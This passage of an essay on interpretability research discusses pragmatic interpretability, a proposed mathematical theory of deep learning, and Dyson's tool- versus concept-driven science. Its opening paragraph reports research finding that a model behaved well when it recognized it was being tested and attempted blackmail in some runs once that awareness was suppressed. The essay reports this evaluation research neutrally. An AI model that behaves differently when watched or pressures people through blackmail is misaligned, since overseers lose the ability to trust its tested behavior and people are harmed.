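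*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) treats Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5 as an example to follow. The model had seemed to behave perfectly, but it had often recognized that it was being tested. Lindsey's team took the difference between its activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted this from its activations during the tests, which raised the rate of bad behavior from 0% to about 8%. The paper points out that this simple method did better than more complex ones. When Gurnee and colleagues later used the Jacobian lens to remove signs of test awareness in a different set of tests, Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. The lens let researchers see what the model had noticed, but they had already been able to expose this kind of problem without it.

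Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead. The team's own post is milder, saying that complete reverse-engineering might still succeed and should continue, but that an additional researcher would probably achieve more on a practical task.

Critics think this could prevent the discoveries the field needs most. One argued, in the Alignment Forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their work around its eventual uses. The argument supports curiosity-driven research well, but it gives little support to building instruments, because Dyson counts both men's revolutions as concept-driven. Another commenter defended the team by citing Kuhn, who thought a framework wins acceptance by solving problems its practitioners consider urgent, though interpretability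 researchers still disagree about which problems are urgent.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more specifically that interpretability takes extra work. If researchers always compare it with methods that ignore a model's insides, the research that survives will be what wins the comparison rather than what explains the most. The team can partly answer this, because some of its tasks test understanding directly. In one, researchers had to discover a hidden goal that others had trained into a model. But such a task still rewards finding a known answer, and it would be hard to design one for a discovery like the rhyme planning before anyone suspected it.

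### The case for a mathematical theory

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), Simon, Kunin and colleagues call interpretability "largely a qualitative science" that depends more on human judgment than on simple laws. They think theory can now supply what it lacks. They want a mathematical account of how networks learn, which they call learning mechanics, to serve as the physics of deep learning, with interpretability as its biology.

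A simple result that they cite shows what such a theory can do. Take a network that multiplies its input by one weight, *w*₁, and then by another, *w*₂. Training in very small steps changes each weight at a rate proportional to the other one:

d*w*₁/d*t* = −*g* *w*₂

d*w*₂/d*t* = −*g* *w*₁

Here *g* measures how the error changes with the product *w*₁*w*₂. The difference *w*₁² − *w*₂² stays constant during training because the two contributions to its rate of change, −2*g* *w*₁*w*₂ and +2*g* *w*₁*w*₂, cancel. Suppose the weights start at 4 and 0, and the task requires multiplying the input by 15. Infinitely many pairs of weights would work, but the theory predicts, without anyone looking inside the trained network, that training must end at 5 and 3, because 25 − 9 = 16 − 0.

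Simon and colleagues list four assumptions that interpretability researchers often rely on and that a theory could make precise. The methods in the last column are examples.

| Assumption | Meaning | Method that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear representation | Features correspond to directions | Jacobian lens |
| Locality | Particular parts of a network do particular jobs | Activation patching |
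| Sparsity | Each feature matters for only a few inputs | Sparse autoencoder |
| Compositionality | Complex calculations consist of simpler ones | Attribution graph |

A theory that explained when these assumptions hold would be very useful, because researchers currently have to test them one case at a time. For example, it might show when the sparsest dictionary is also the correct one. Researchers looking for universal features need a theory too. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that networks represent data more similarly as they improve, but also a 2026 result that this depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

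Simon and colleagues accept that extending their theory from two weights to a language model with billions will take considerable time, but answer that partial theories are already useful. Developers can use one to choose training settings on a small model that still work on a much wider one. Simon and colleagues also admit that their theory would be too low-level to deal with meaning on its own. Nobody can write down a formula that distinguishes pictures of dogs from pictures of cats, which is why people train networks to do it.

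Their historical example is the steam engine, which engineers built before physicists developed thermodynamics to explain it. The example fits deep learning well, since trained networks also work without a theory to explain them. It lends less support to the hope for a microscope, because physicists were trying to explain the steam engine, not using it as an instrument to observe something else.

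### Which of Dyson's descriptions fits

Interpretability research has mostly discovered new things that then need explaining, which Dyson described as the work of tools. Before researchers looked inside Haiku, nobody knew that it could choose a rhyme in advance or use one feature for both sums and citations, so they weren't using a new concept to explain a known fact.

Concepts have nevertheless guided how researchers build the instruments. The idea of superposition came before the sparse autoencoders that researchers used to undo it, and global workspace theory came before the Jacobian lens. Dyson's two categories describe what a revolution achieves, so they leave out how concepts shape its instruments. Galison's account fits this history better because he allows instruments, experiments and theories to lead at different times and expects instruments to have theory built into them.

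Neither description fits completely, because a revolution also needs an explanation of the new discoveries that changes how a field works. The best example so far of a discovery that was later explained comes from a very small network. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied a network that had learned to add numbers on a "clock" with 113 hours. They found that it represented the numbers as angles and added them by rotation, which nobody had designed it to do. Later that year, Depen Morwani and colleagues showed mathematically, for a simpler network, why training favors solutions built from the sine and cosine waves that describe such rotations. This sequence fits Dyson's account of tool-driven science, which requires a theory to explain discoveries made with a tool. No comparable theory yet explains the rhyme planning in Haiku.
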